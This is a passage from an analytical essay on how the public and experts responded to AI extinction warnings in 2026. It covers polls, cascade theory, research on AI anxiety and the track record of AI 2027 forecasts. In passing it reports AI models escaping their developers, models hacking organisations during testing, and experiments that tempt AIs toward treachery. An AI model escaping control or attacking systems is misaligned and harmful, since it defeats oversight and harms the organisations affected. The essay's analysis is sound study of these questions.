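Opinion can diverge between groups even when the national total stays flat. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026 and finds that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are about three in ten adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than 6 points to the national figure. That is not much more than the spring poll's 3.8-point margin of error, so some of the rise could have happened before April without a visible change in the total.

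The comparison spans three years, so the rise in worry among liberals should not be attributed to Coxon. Party politics is a plausible cause. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, before Coxon resigned, the pattern had reversed, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusting it. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings of extinction, and many voters were probably either following him or reacting against him. Conservatives lived through the same AI incidents as liberals, so if those incidents alone explained the rise, conservatives should have become at least a little more worried too.

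Quinnipiac asked people before and after Coxon's post whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, 53% did. A comparison with the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share expecting more good was 34% both times. Views of AI had worsened well before September and did not worsen further after Coxon's widely seen warning.

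That is some evidence against a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which a frightening message about extinction makes everything about AI look worse. It is weaker evidence about people's views on extinction itself, because someone can become convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still find it useful for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. However, YouGov titled a report later that month *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, so some kinds of concern may have risen.

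Even a clear rise on YouGov's question would not show that people had raised their p(doom). A commenter on the forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that the question is ambiguous. People can report how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be if it happened. Someone who switches from the first reading to the second after a week of frightening headlines will look more concerned without having changed their mind.

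### How an availability cascade works

The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about probability neglect, theorize that a belief can spread through a whole society without new evidence, in a process they call an availability cascade. It begins when someone makes a claim in public, for example that AI will probably kill everyone. People who had no opinion hear the claim, and it then comes to mind more easily, which makes it seem more plausible (the availability heuristic). Some of them repeat it, so others hear it from several people, find it more plausible still, and repeat it in turn. Journalists then report that everybody is talking about the claim, which gives people another reason to think of it. Eventually, most people may believe the claim even though nobody has checked it since it was first made.

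Lichtenberg pairs this with a related idea, the information cascade, in which people copy each other for good reasons. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. People announce their opinions one after another, and anyone who is torn goes with their own evidence. If the first two people both say the claim is true, the third should agree even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everybody after that. The odds that the crowd is right depend only on the first two people:

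(2/3 ÷ 1/3)² = 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%

A thousand people who agree in this way are no better informed than the first two. If each person had said what their own evidence showed without hearing the others, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Both kinds of cascade can spread true and false warnings in the same way, so the number of views on Coxon's post is not evidence of whether he is right. The endorsements from Hubinger and Marks are some evidence, because both know things about Anthropic's models that outsiders don't. But they work at the same company, see the same experiments and talk to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

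The cascade theory fits the large differences in reach. Cascades often start from something arbitrary, such as which large accounts share a post in its first hour. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, yet Coxon's had around 25 times as many views, which would be hard to explain if people were responding only to the argument.

The posts were less alike than Lichtenberg suggests, though. The line he quotes from Leike is about a company's culture, and Sharma wrote about several global crises. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone and gave a date. A claim may spread further because it is more frightening, much as people in the 63-country climate trial were most willing to share the gloomy message.

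### Incidents, insiders and data centres

People may also have paid attention in September because they had better reasons to. Besides the escaped OpenAI models, there was a report, linked by PBS, that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing. Such incidents are real evidence about a step that nearly all takeover stories share, in which an AI acts against its makers' wishes. They don't show that an AI could defeat humanity, but they gave anyone who had thought the idea was science fiction good grounds to reconsider.

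When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This suggests the incidents were not the main cause, since they should have made people mostly fear AI that acts on its own. Still, a third of the public is a large share for a fear that had few real examples a year earlier.

The messengers' credibility could also matter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and that he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to the charge that he was marketing, though it doesn't apply to colleagues who stayed. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful.

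Sincere warnings can still be wrong. A writer for the AI newsletter Interconnects considers Coxon genuine and well-intentioned but puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing". Axios takes the insiders seriously because they see models that the public doesn't, but acknowledges that outsiders can't check warnings this vague. People who already fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which creates a selection effect. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that better information makes people more afraid, or that the most worried people joined first and have had the most time to be promoted.

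The speaker's credibility can't explain why this warning spread further than earlier ones. Coxon was a junior employee. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent scientist, drew a much smaller political reaction when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that Americans were already angry about data centres. When Hinton resigned, hardly anybody had an opinion about them. By March 2026, 71% of adults opposed new AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll reported by Tangle. Lichtenberg cites a later Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% were worried about rising electricity rates. On this account, Coxon gave people who already disliked the industry a much stronger reason to do so.

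This explains the politicians better than it explains the public. A senator whose voters are furious about power bills risks little by calling AI dangerous, whatever the senator thinks of the extinction argument. But a high power bill is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, so someone who moves from the first worry to the second is relying on a general feeling about AI, much as the affect heuristic predicts.

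All three conditions held by the time more than 1,100 employees signed the July letter. The OpenAI models had escaped, opinion had turned against data centres, and the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic. The letter made news, but far less than one person's resignation in September, so the three conditions together were not enough. They may have been necessary, since Sharma's letter, which appeared before most of them held, faded. The September resignation also had an explicit claim of extinction, a personal sacrifice, a colleague's number and probably some luck in who shared the post first.

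A cascade may well have drawn attention to the warnings, but it is much less clear that it changed what people believe. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can make people appear to agree far more than they do. Something like this seems to have happened here. Millions of people discussed extinction, but the flat answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question suggest that the public's overall view of AI did not change.

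### What people did

Politicians reacted fastest. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for fellow senators, but he had proposed his bill to ban superintelligent AI before Coxon resigned, so the bill was not a result of the post.

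The AI companies seem to have taken the public mood more seriously than the polls alone justified. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described them as being in "full panic" the week of the post. They most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections.

Ordinary people had been acting against the AI industry for months, though mostly over land, water and electricity. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. Protection motivation theory would predict this pattern, because residents who go to a planning meeting can see what they are trying to stop and have a fair chance of stopping it. They have no comparable way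 to influence whether superintelligence gets built.

Support for national measures is broad, but people give nothing up by expressing it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Politico's, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. But in the poll Jain describes, of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, hardly any of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues. No one seems to have repeated that question since September, and doing so would be a better way to gauge the effect of Coxon's warning than measuring concern again.

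Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans' use of AI was rising as their views of it soured. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% of respondents used AI tools at least daily and 26% never did. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

Someone who sincerely puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% can keep using a chatbot without contradiction, because giving it up would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. Someone worried about the climate may likewise still drive to work. Everyday use is therefore weak evidence for or against sincere worry. Votes, donations and career changes would be better evidence, because people make them partly to change the outcome.

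One reported response was an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, someone threw a petrol bomb that got no further than a driveway gate. The post says the attacker was carrying documents describing a belief that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. A personal blog is weak evidence for the facts of a criminal case, and a court would have to establish the attacker's intent and motive.

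If the account is right, the attacker held a belief about AI that many peaceful people share, but that doesn't show that a story or an argument caused the attack. The belief may have been the motive, or it may have influenced the choice of target for violence that had other causes. The attack came five months before Coxon's post, so the post can't have contributed. To find out whether extinction warnings make violence more likely, researchers would have to compare people exposed to them with similar people who weren't, and such attacks are so rare that even a very large study might not include one.

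## How anxious do AI catastrophe warnings make people?

Violence is an extremely rare response to AI warnings. Distress is surely far more common, but nobody knows how common, because hardly any studies have followed people after they read one to see whether the fear lasted.

One viewer of the *AI 2027* video may feel dread for an evening and forget about it by the weekend. Another may think about it most days for months while still working, sleeping and seeing friends. Anxiety becomes clinically significant when it causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American diagnostic manual requires excessive worry about several things, on more days than not, for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control and have symptoms such as poor sleep or muscle tension.

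When someone tells a pollster they are "very concerned", they may be in any of these states or none. YouGov's polls on AI ending the human race did not ask how often people thought about it or whether it kept them awake. A person can calmly report being very concerned, as a judgment about what society should take seriously. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans that fits this reading. In that survey, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

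Answers about one danger also partly reflect a general attitude to AI. The survey covered 16 dangers, from scams to superintelligence. Clearer Thinking found, in its technical report, that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone who says they are very concerned about extinction may therefore be expressing a broad unease about AI.

### What therapists report

Since the warnings of September 2026, journalists have asked therapists whether clients talk about AI, and some therapists say their clients do so constantly. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Thompson says that even clients who don't work in technology bring up AI. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for the feeling of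 not knowing whether the next advance will help people or threaten them.

Such accounts are good evidence that the subject comes up in therapy, but Silicon Valley is an unusual place, and a few therapists can't tell us how many people are affected. The therapists also can't easily tell whether AI caused the distress, because anxious people often worry about whatever is in the news. In another year, some of these clients might have talked about the climate or a pandemic.

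A survey of clinicians would be more informative. The Royal College of Psychiatrists ran one about the environment, and *Children and youth in the climate crisis* reports that 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists had seen young people distressed about the environment. Even this figure counts psychiatrists, not patients, so a psychiatrist who saw one such child all year counts as much as one who saw such a child every day.

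Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, found that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. K99.1FM's *Survey* (2026), an article written for Thriveworks, reports this widely republished figure. Thriveworks benefits if readers decide that their worries need professional help. The article also lists privacy, fake images and unwanted software features among the causes, so the figure is very weak evidence about fear of extinction.

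### Questionnaires about AI anxiety

In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) describes AI anxiety as a stress response that can aggravate existing problems, and says it is not an established diagnosis. Jo wants clinicians to distinguish passing concern from trouble adjusting that disrupts someone's life, and from a worsening of earlier anxiety or depression. Jo also suggests that imagined scenarios and experts' warnings may strengthen fears about human survival. That is plausible, but most of the studies in the review questioned people only once, so they can't show that a warning caused lasting anxiety.

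The standard questionnaire on AI anxiety barely covers catastrophe. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, gave it to 3,270 adults in January 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with 21 statements from 1 to 7. The average total was 69.6 out of 147, or about 3.3 per statement, slightly on the side of disagreement. People with more AI anxiety also tended to have more symptoms of general anxiety, but the correlation was only 0.34, so either one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

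The statements are mostly about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, depending on it and finding humanlike robots creepy. Two mention AI getting out of control or robots becoming independent, and none mentions extinction. Retired people had some of the highest scores although they have no job to lose, perhaps because so many statements are about learning new technology.

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with AI. They adapted a general questionnaire about matters such as death, guilt and meaninglessness by putting a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT, so those participants were presumably describing how they felt about death in general.

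In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano also found that lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while people more familiar with technology had more favourable ones. In *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, Hedrih (2026) reports that most of the 402 participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The survey dates from June 2023, though, so it doesn't capture reactions to later warnings.

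Knowing more about AI does not always reassure people. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found that better-informed people tended to be more sensitive to AI's social and ethical risks. In Travis M.'s survey, self-rated knowledge did not predict concern. These studies measured different things. Someone who enjoys trying new software has little reason to fear learning to use AI, but someone who reads a lot about AI's effects on society may find more to worry about.

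Travis M.'s survey also included a rough test of whether information about danger makes people more worried. Participants rated their general concern about AI, read descriptions of all 16 dangers, and rated it again. One description included the warning that superintelligence could mean "the end of all life on earth". Participants' general concern did not rise, but most were worried from the start. The descriptions were also short, and a gripping story might have had more effect.

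### Losing a job and losing everything

Much of what people call AI anxiety is about work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which 41% of American workers worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete. It also describes artificial intelligence replacement dysfunction, a proposed condition that combines fear of job loss with feelings such as worthlessness and helplessness. It is not a formal diagnosis. In Travis M.'s survey, job losses ranked fourth of the 16 concerns and superintelligence thirteenth, although the differences in the middle of the list were small.

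Futurism's *AI Anxiety* quotes Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, who keeps hearing the question "Where do I fit now?" The question expresses a fear of having nothing left to offer, which people can feel even if they expect humanity to survive.

People who fear losing work to AI need different help from people who fear extinction. A translator who is losing clients to AI can retrain, and workers who feel confident using AI tools tend to find them less stressful. Neither retraining nor learning to use a chatbot would prevent extinction or help people adapt to it.

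Other people are distressed by what AI is already doing. In *Anxiety*, Guest (2026), who works in an AI-related university department, writes about the erosion of "what feels like everything". Guest notes that anxiety, unlike stress, usually continues after its cause has gone, but that AI never goes away, so the two are hard to tell apart. Counting Guest, the translator and a frightened reader of *AI 2027* as three cases of AI anxiety would greatly overstate the effect of extinction warnings.

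### Climate anxiety as a comparison

Researchers know much more about anxiety over climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. According to *Hope and Fear*, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening, 39% were hesitant to have children, and 45% said their feelings about the climate negatively affected their daily lives.

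Polls about AI rarely ask whether worry affects daily life, but they should, because many worried people report no such effect. Even if everyone who reported an effect was also very worried, more than one in ten participants were very worried and reported none. In a 2023 survey of young American adults that also counted milder worry, 85% were worried and 38% reported an effect, so at least 47% were worried but didn't report one.

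The 45% is not a rate of mental illness either. Participants judged for themselves how the climate affected them, and some may have meant that it only occasionally made them feel bad. The 2026 *Scoping review* of studies of young people found that researchers define climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress inconsistently. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56% of Hickman's participants believed that "humanity is doomed", but many of them were probably expressing despair rather than estimating the probability of extinction.

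Worry about a distant danger can also be low for years. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* cites a 2009 Swedish survey in which 70% of children and 38% of adolescents worried little or not at all about the climate. Hickman's ten-country survey did not include Sweden, so the two surveys can't measure a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that today's level of anxiety about AI is permanent.

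*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* says that climate anxiety often goes with environmental action, though intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse people. According to the paper, climate anxiety is more likely to help when people also have hope and ways of coping.

That association doesn't establish that anxiety leads to action. Fear may lead a teenager to join a campaign, but a teenager who joins for other reasons may become frightened by the bad news at meetings. Reading the science may also cause both the fear and the activism. The same problem affects another of Hickman's results, described in *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, that distress was associated with a feeling that governments had betrayed young people. An experiment can show the direction of causation, but the 63-country climate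 trial, in which a gloomy message had mixed effects on action, tested only a few minutes of bad feeling. To learn about lasting anxiety, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether anxiety or activism tends to come first.

### Dread among people who follow AI risk closely

People who work on AI risk, or read about it every day, hear far more warnings than the public does. In online discussions, some describe depression, burnout and psychotic breakdowns. Others say they could no longer enjoy a free afternoon because every hour seemed to matter to humanity's survival. But some think AI will probably kill everyone and feel no panic. One of them worried about being too calm, pictured the catastrophe to test their own sincerity, and felt a quiet sadness. People with strong reactions are probably more likely to write about them, so these accounts show the range of responses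 but not how common each one is.

A 2022 essay by someone who had stopped living in dread of AI after a severe depression set off a long argument about where that dread comes from. The essay argues that a pounding heart and quick breathing prepare a person to fight or run in the next few minutes, which doesn't help against AI. It concludes that people in this state are reacting to something else, usually an older pain, and that thinking about AI distracts them from that pain. It accepts that AI may be dangerous, but advises them to deal with the pain first, because frightened people are in no condition to judge the danger or reduce it.

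The advice may be good for some people, because panic helps someone escape a fire but makes it harder to read a technical paper. But a panicking person isn't necessarily mistaken about the world. A patient waiting for biopsy results may have a pounding heart all week, even though no immediate action will help, and may still be right about what is at stake.

Several readers replied that they were afraid because they did not want the people they loved to die, which would be a fitting response if the danger is real. A fitting emotion can still be useless or harmful, so both sides could be right about the same person. Critics also objected that the argument would work equally well against any cause people care about, and that it treated disagreement as a further symptom, which made it impossible to refute. The argument also has trouble explaining the calm pessimists, since terror can't be sustaining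 their belief.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) gives a harsher psychological explanation of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Hamiel calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and says that Coxon has been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". If Coxon's workplace did distort his judgment, his word should count for less, but whether the claim is true would still depend on what AI systems can do and will try to do. Coxon's supporters could just as easily say that Hamiel dismisses the danger because it is unpleasant to think about.

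Evidence could help show whether distress makes people think an AI catastrophe is likely or whether that belief causes the distress. If distress causes the belief, anxious people should raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe more than calm people after reading the same scenario, and relieving their anxiety should lower those estimates even if they have learned nothing new about AI. If the belief causes the distress, treating their anxiety should leave their estimates roughly unchanged, and good news about AI safety should make them feel better. The link between neuroticism and pessimism about AI doesn't show which explanation is right, because anxious people might exaggerate a danger or notice a real one sooner.

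Researchers could randomly assign people who are distressed about AI to immediate treatment or a waiting list, and ask both groups before and after how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question their thoughts, including overestimates of probability, so their estimates might fall only because the therapist had challenged them directly. Treating insomnia or physical tension would be a better test. Even then, a fall would show that distress had raised these patients' estimates, but not what the right estimate is.

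### Coping without looking away

CBT is a well-tested treatment for anxiety in general, but Jo notes that few researchers have tested any treatment for anxiety about AI. In Jo's example of CBT, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" learns to think that it may automate some tasks while human judgment and relationships still matter. A therapist can often check that against the patient's actual work. Nobody knows the correct probability of extinction, so a therapist can't guide a patient towards it, but they can still point out reasoning errors, such as treating a possibility as a certainty or reading only the bad news.

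Jo also suggests that people who avoid AI should gradually start using it for simple tasks, such as summarising a document. This could well reduce their fear of using AI, but it should not reassure anyone about superintelligence, because a chatbot safely summarising a document is hardly evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

Acceptance and commitment therapy seems better suited to a danger of unknown size. Patients learn to notice that they are having a frightening thought, without trying to get rid of it, and to carry on with what they value. They don't have to decide whether the thought is true, so they can feel better without changing their estimate of the risk.

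Jo also recommends choosing a few reliable sources of AI news, limiting time on them and avoiding them before bed. Someone who swaps fifty alarming posts a day for one careful article a week may end up calmer and better informed. Giving up the news altogether might calm them just as much but leave them uninformed.

Young people who worry about the climate also cope in different ways. According to *Children's Coping in Disasters*, some look for information or take action, some avoid the subject or play it down, and some acknowledge the threat while finding reasons for hope. In Witte's model, playing down the threat is fear control, whereas this kind of hope is meant to keep people aware of the threat. These findings come from qualitative research, which can show what young people do but not which approach works best.

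In a trial that measured only distress, a treatment could appear to succeed by making people stop thinking about AI. Researchers would also need to check whether patients still followed the subject and changed their minds when the evidence changed. Losing interest in AI risk may be worth it for someone who hasn't slept properly in months, but it would be much worse for someone whose job is to make AI systems safe.

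## Does writing scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

People might learn something from writing a scenario even if it misleads its readers. *AI 2027* can be read in an afternoon, but its writers spent more than a year deciding what should happen in it. They wrote the months up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies.

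### Why forecasters write stories

Kokotajlo had used the method before, in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He says he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He argues that most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas the real world runs from past to future.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives several reasons for writing scenarios. He says that writing one can show that a future that seemed crazy consists of steps that each make sense, or that a future that seemed likely has plot holes the writer can't fix. People who argue about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" can also compare their scenarios to find out what they disagree about. He considers scenario writing a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people give probabilities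 for specific events.

The team's next scenario shows how writing a story can make forecasters check that its parts fit together. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it. Someone making a list of separate forecasts could miss such a gap. They could give a 40% chance to a verified pause by 2028 and a 10% chance to the necessary technology by then without noticing that the two numbers conflict.

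Writing a story can also raise questions that the writer had not thought to ask. While writing about 2026, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and he told Collier that the question had not occurred to him before.

*AI 2027* also aims to make claims that people can check years later. But a forecast can be specific enough to check without having a plot. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions and grades them the following year.

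Writing a forecast as a story can make it harder to check. Lifland told AXRP that the main points of *AI 2027* were what the team thought most likely, but that they also had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. For example, they made themselves choose particular goals for the AI, although such goals are very hard to predict. If a grader counts every statement equally, the score will mix the team's beliefs with details they added for the plot.

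### Testing a policy against a story

The same group, AI Futures Project, also wants people who propose AI policies to write scenarios. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks them to describe a plausible future in which their policy makes things better, to keep asking what happens next, and to check at each step whether every company and government is acting in its own interests. Doing this will show, for instance, whether an AI treaty works only if nobody tries to cheat.

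One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Such a law might have prevented some risky products early in *AI 2027*, but it offers little help when the leading company must decide whether to stop using a system that may be misaligned, because stopping would mean losing its lead to a Chinese rival. Another example is retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining has worked with earlier technologies because there were other jobs to move to, but an AI that can do all office work might soon be able to do the new jobs as well.

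The group treats this test as a minimum standard, like requiring a blueprint from a construction firm. A firm without a blueprint shouldn't get the contract, but having one doesn't prove that the building will stand. The result also depends heavily on which story people choose. Liability looks weak in a story about a race and a misaligned AI, but might look strong in one about criminals misusing a product. The group accepts this, and says the test is partly meant to get people arguing about which future is more plausible.

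The group also admits that the method has drawbacks. Being concrete can make writers more confident even while they remain confused about the parts they skipped. They can also become too attached to one future, because a scenario they have written in detail is easier to imagine than those they haven't. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many different futures, and plans to write more scenarios.

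Government planners usually start with several futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting stories. This is scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as a group of methods for evaluating strategies under uncertainty. The planners don't claim to know which story will come true, and they expect the real future to mix elements of several. They can't score such a set as a forecast, but they can check whether a policy would work in all five stories.

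### What experiments have found

Psychologists and management researchers have studied scenarios for decades, mostly in business and politics. They have found stronger evidence that scenarios broaden people's thinking than that scenarios make forecasts more accurate.

In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which people gave ranges for uncertain quantities, such as a future price, before and after working with several scenarios. Their ranges generally widened. This is probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. When people say they are 90% sure that a quantity lies within a range, it falls outside that range much more than 10% of the time. But a range can also be too wide, so the widening alone does not show that people became better calibrated.

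Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reported in 1996 that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, even when the scenarios conflicted. People who read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges, so they expressed more uncertainty while feeling more confident. Perhaps considering several futures makes people feel that they understand the subject.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock describes a more serious problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to consider possible futures for countries including Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and Japan. They worked through increasingly detailed ways each outcome could come about, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Only one outcome per country could happen, but the experts' probabilities added up to well over 100%. Considering each outcome in detail had made it seem more likely, and few experts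 lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate.

Suppose an expert gives 60% to Quebec staying in Canada on existing terms, 40% to a new constitutional deal and 30% to secession, for a total of 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 46%, 31% and 23%, which add up to 100%. But if one scenario was more gripping than the others, its share will still be too large.

The scenario exercise most reduced the accuracy of the experts who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock calls them foxes, people who draw on many ideas and readily see other points of view. They could imagine how almost any future might come about, so they gave too many futures too much probability and overrated dramatic changes that mostly did not happen.

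That last result might not carry over to AI. Quebec is still part of Canada, so anyone who took stories of change seriously was likely to do badly. AI has changed much faster than most forecasters expected, so a method that makes people take change more seriously could have improved their forecasts. But people would still give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

An experiment published in 2019 by Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal measured accuracy directly. Participants forecast demand for products from charts of past sales. Those who also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product made less accurate forecasts and worse decisions about how much to produce than those who received only the charts. They seem to have focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen, they believed the optimistic scenario and dismissed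 the pessimistic one, so they mistook random variation for a trend. Forecasters who have just seen an impressive new AI system could make the same mistake, although AI progress has real trends as well as noise.

Participants in that experiment read scenarios rather than writing them. An older study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, used a task closer to writing. They asked people to explain events described as having already happened, certain to happen, or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference.

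This study counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not check whether they were correct, so it doesn't prove, as business writers often claim, that imagining a failure in advance makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The finding supports the claim that scenario writers will think of more ways for something to happen, but not that they will judge its probability better. The earlier experiments on explanation suggest that the extra reasons may also make them too sure of the outcome.

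### The forecast from 2021

The best example in favor of AI scenarios is the one Kokotajlo published more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't know when it was written might take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years.

The scenario describes companies paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, a chip battle between the United States and China, and a shift from building bigger models to letting them work longer before they answer. AI assistants become useful for serious work in its version of 2026. It also predicts that researchers will set up situations in which an AI can gain from treachery, and that people will argue about what the results mean, as they have.

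*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The evaluation is rough. One person spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide which sentences counted as predictions. One of them, "The hype is building", was easy to get right in a growing industry. However, the grader thought none of the wrong predictions had been easy.

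Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate territories by 2026, with one run by a Christian coalition that had its own email and payment systems. Nothing like that happened. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he thinks there might be more covert propaganda than anyone can see. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Agents arrived in about 2025, but companies had trained them on coding, mathematics and web research.

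The Diplomacy mistake shows why a score for a story can mislead. That part of the story was right that AI agents would arrive but wrong about how. A reader who cares about the date might give it full marks, while one who wants to know how to make AI agents safe needs a correct explanation of how they arrive.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own newer scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

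| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the team averaged across categories instead. This made their forecast look worse, which is a reason to trust the grading, although they graded their own forecast.

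The team also used the scenario to adjust its timeline. If progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence might happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved this estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Few other forecasts are detailed enough to allow such a calculation. However, it assumes that the pace of progress stays fairly steady, which contradicts the central claim of *AI 2027*.

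Later gradings were somewhat more favourable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at about 70–90%. By April 2026, an outside project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, had followed 53 predictions for a year. It classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. Four predictions were behind, and most of the rest were still emerging or impossible to test. Some events came early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before the comparable system in the story.

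### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with technical appendices, including a model of when AI would outperform the best human coders. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of that model.

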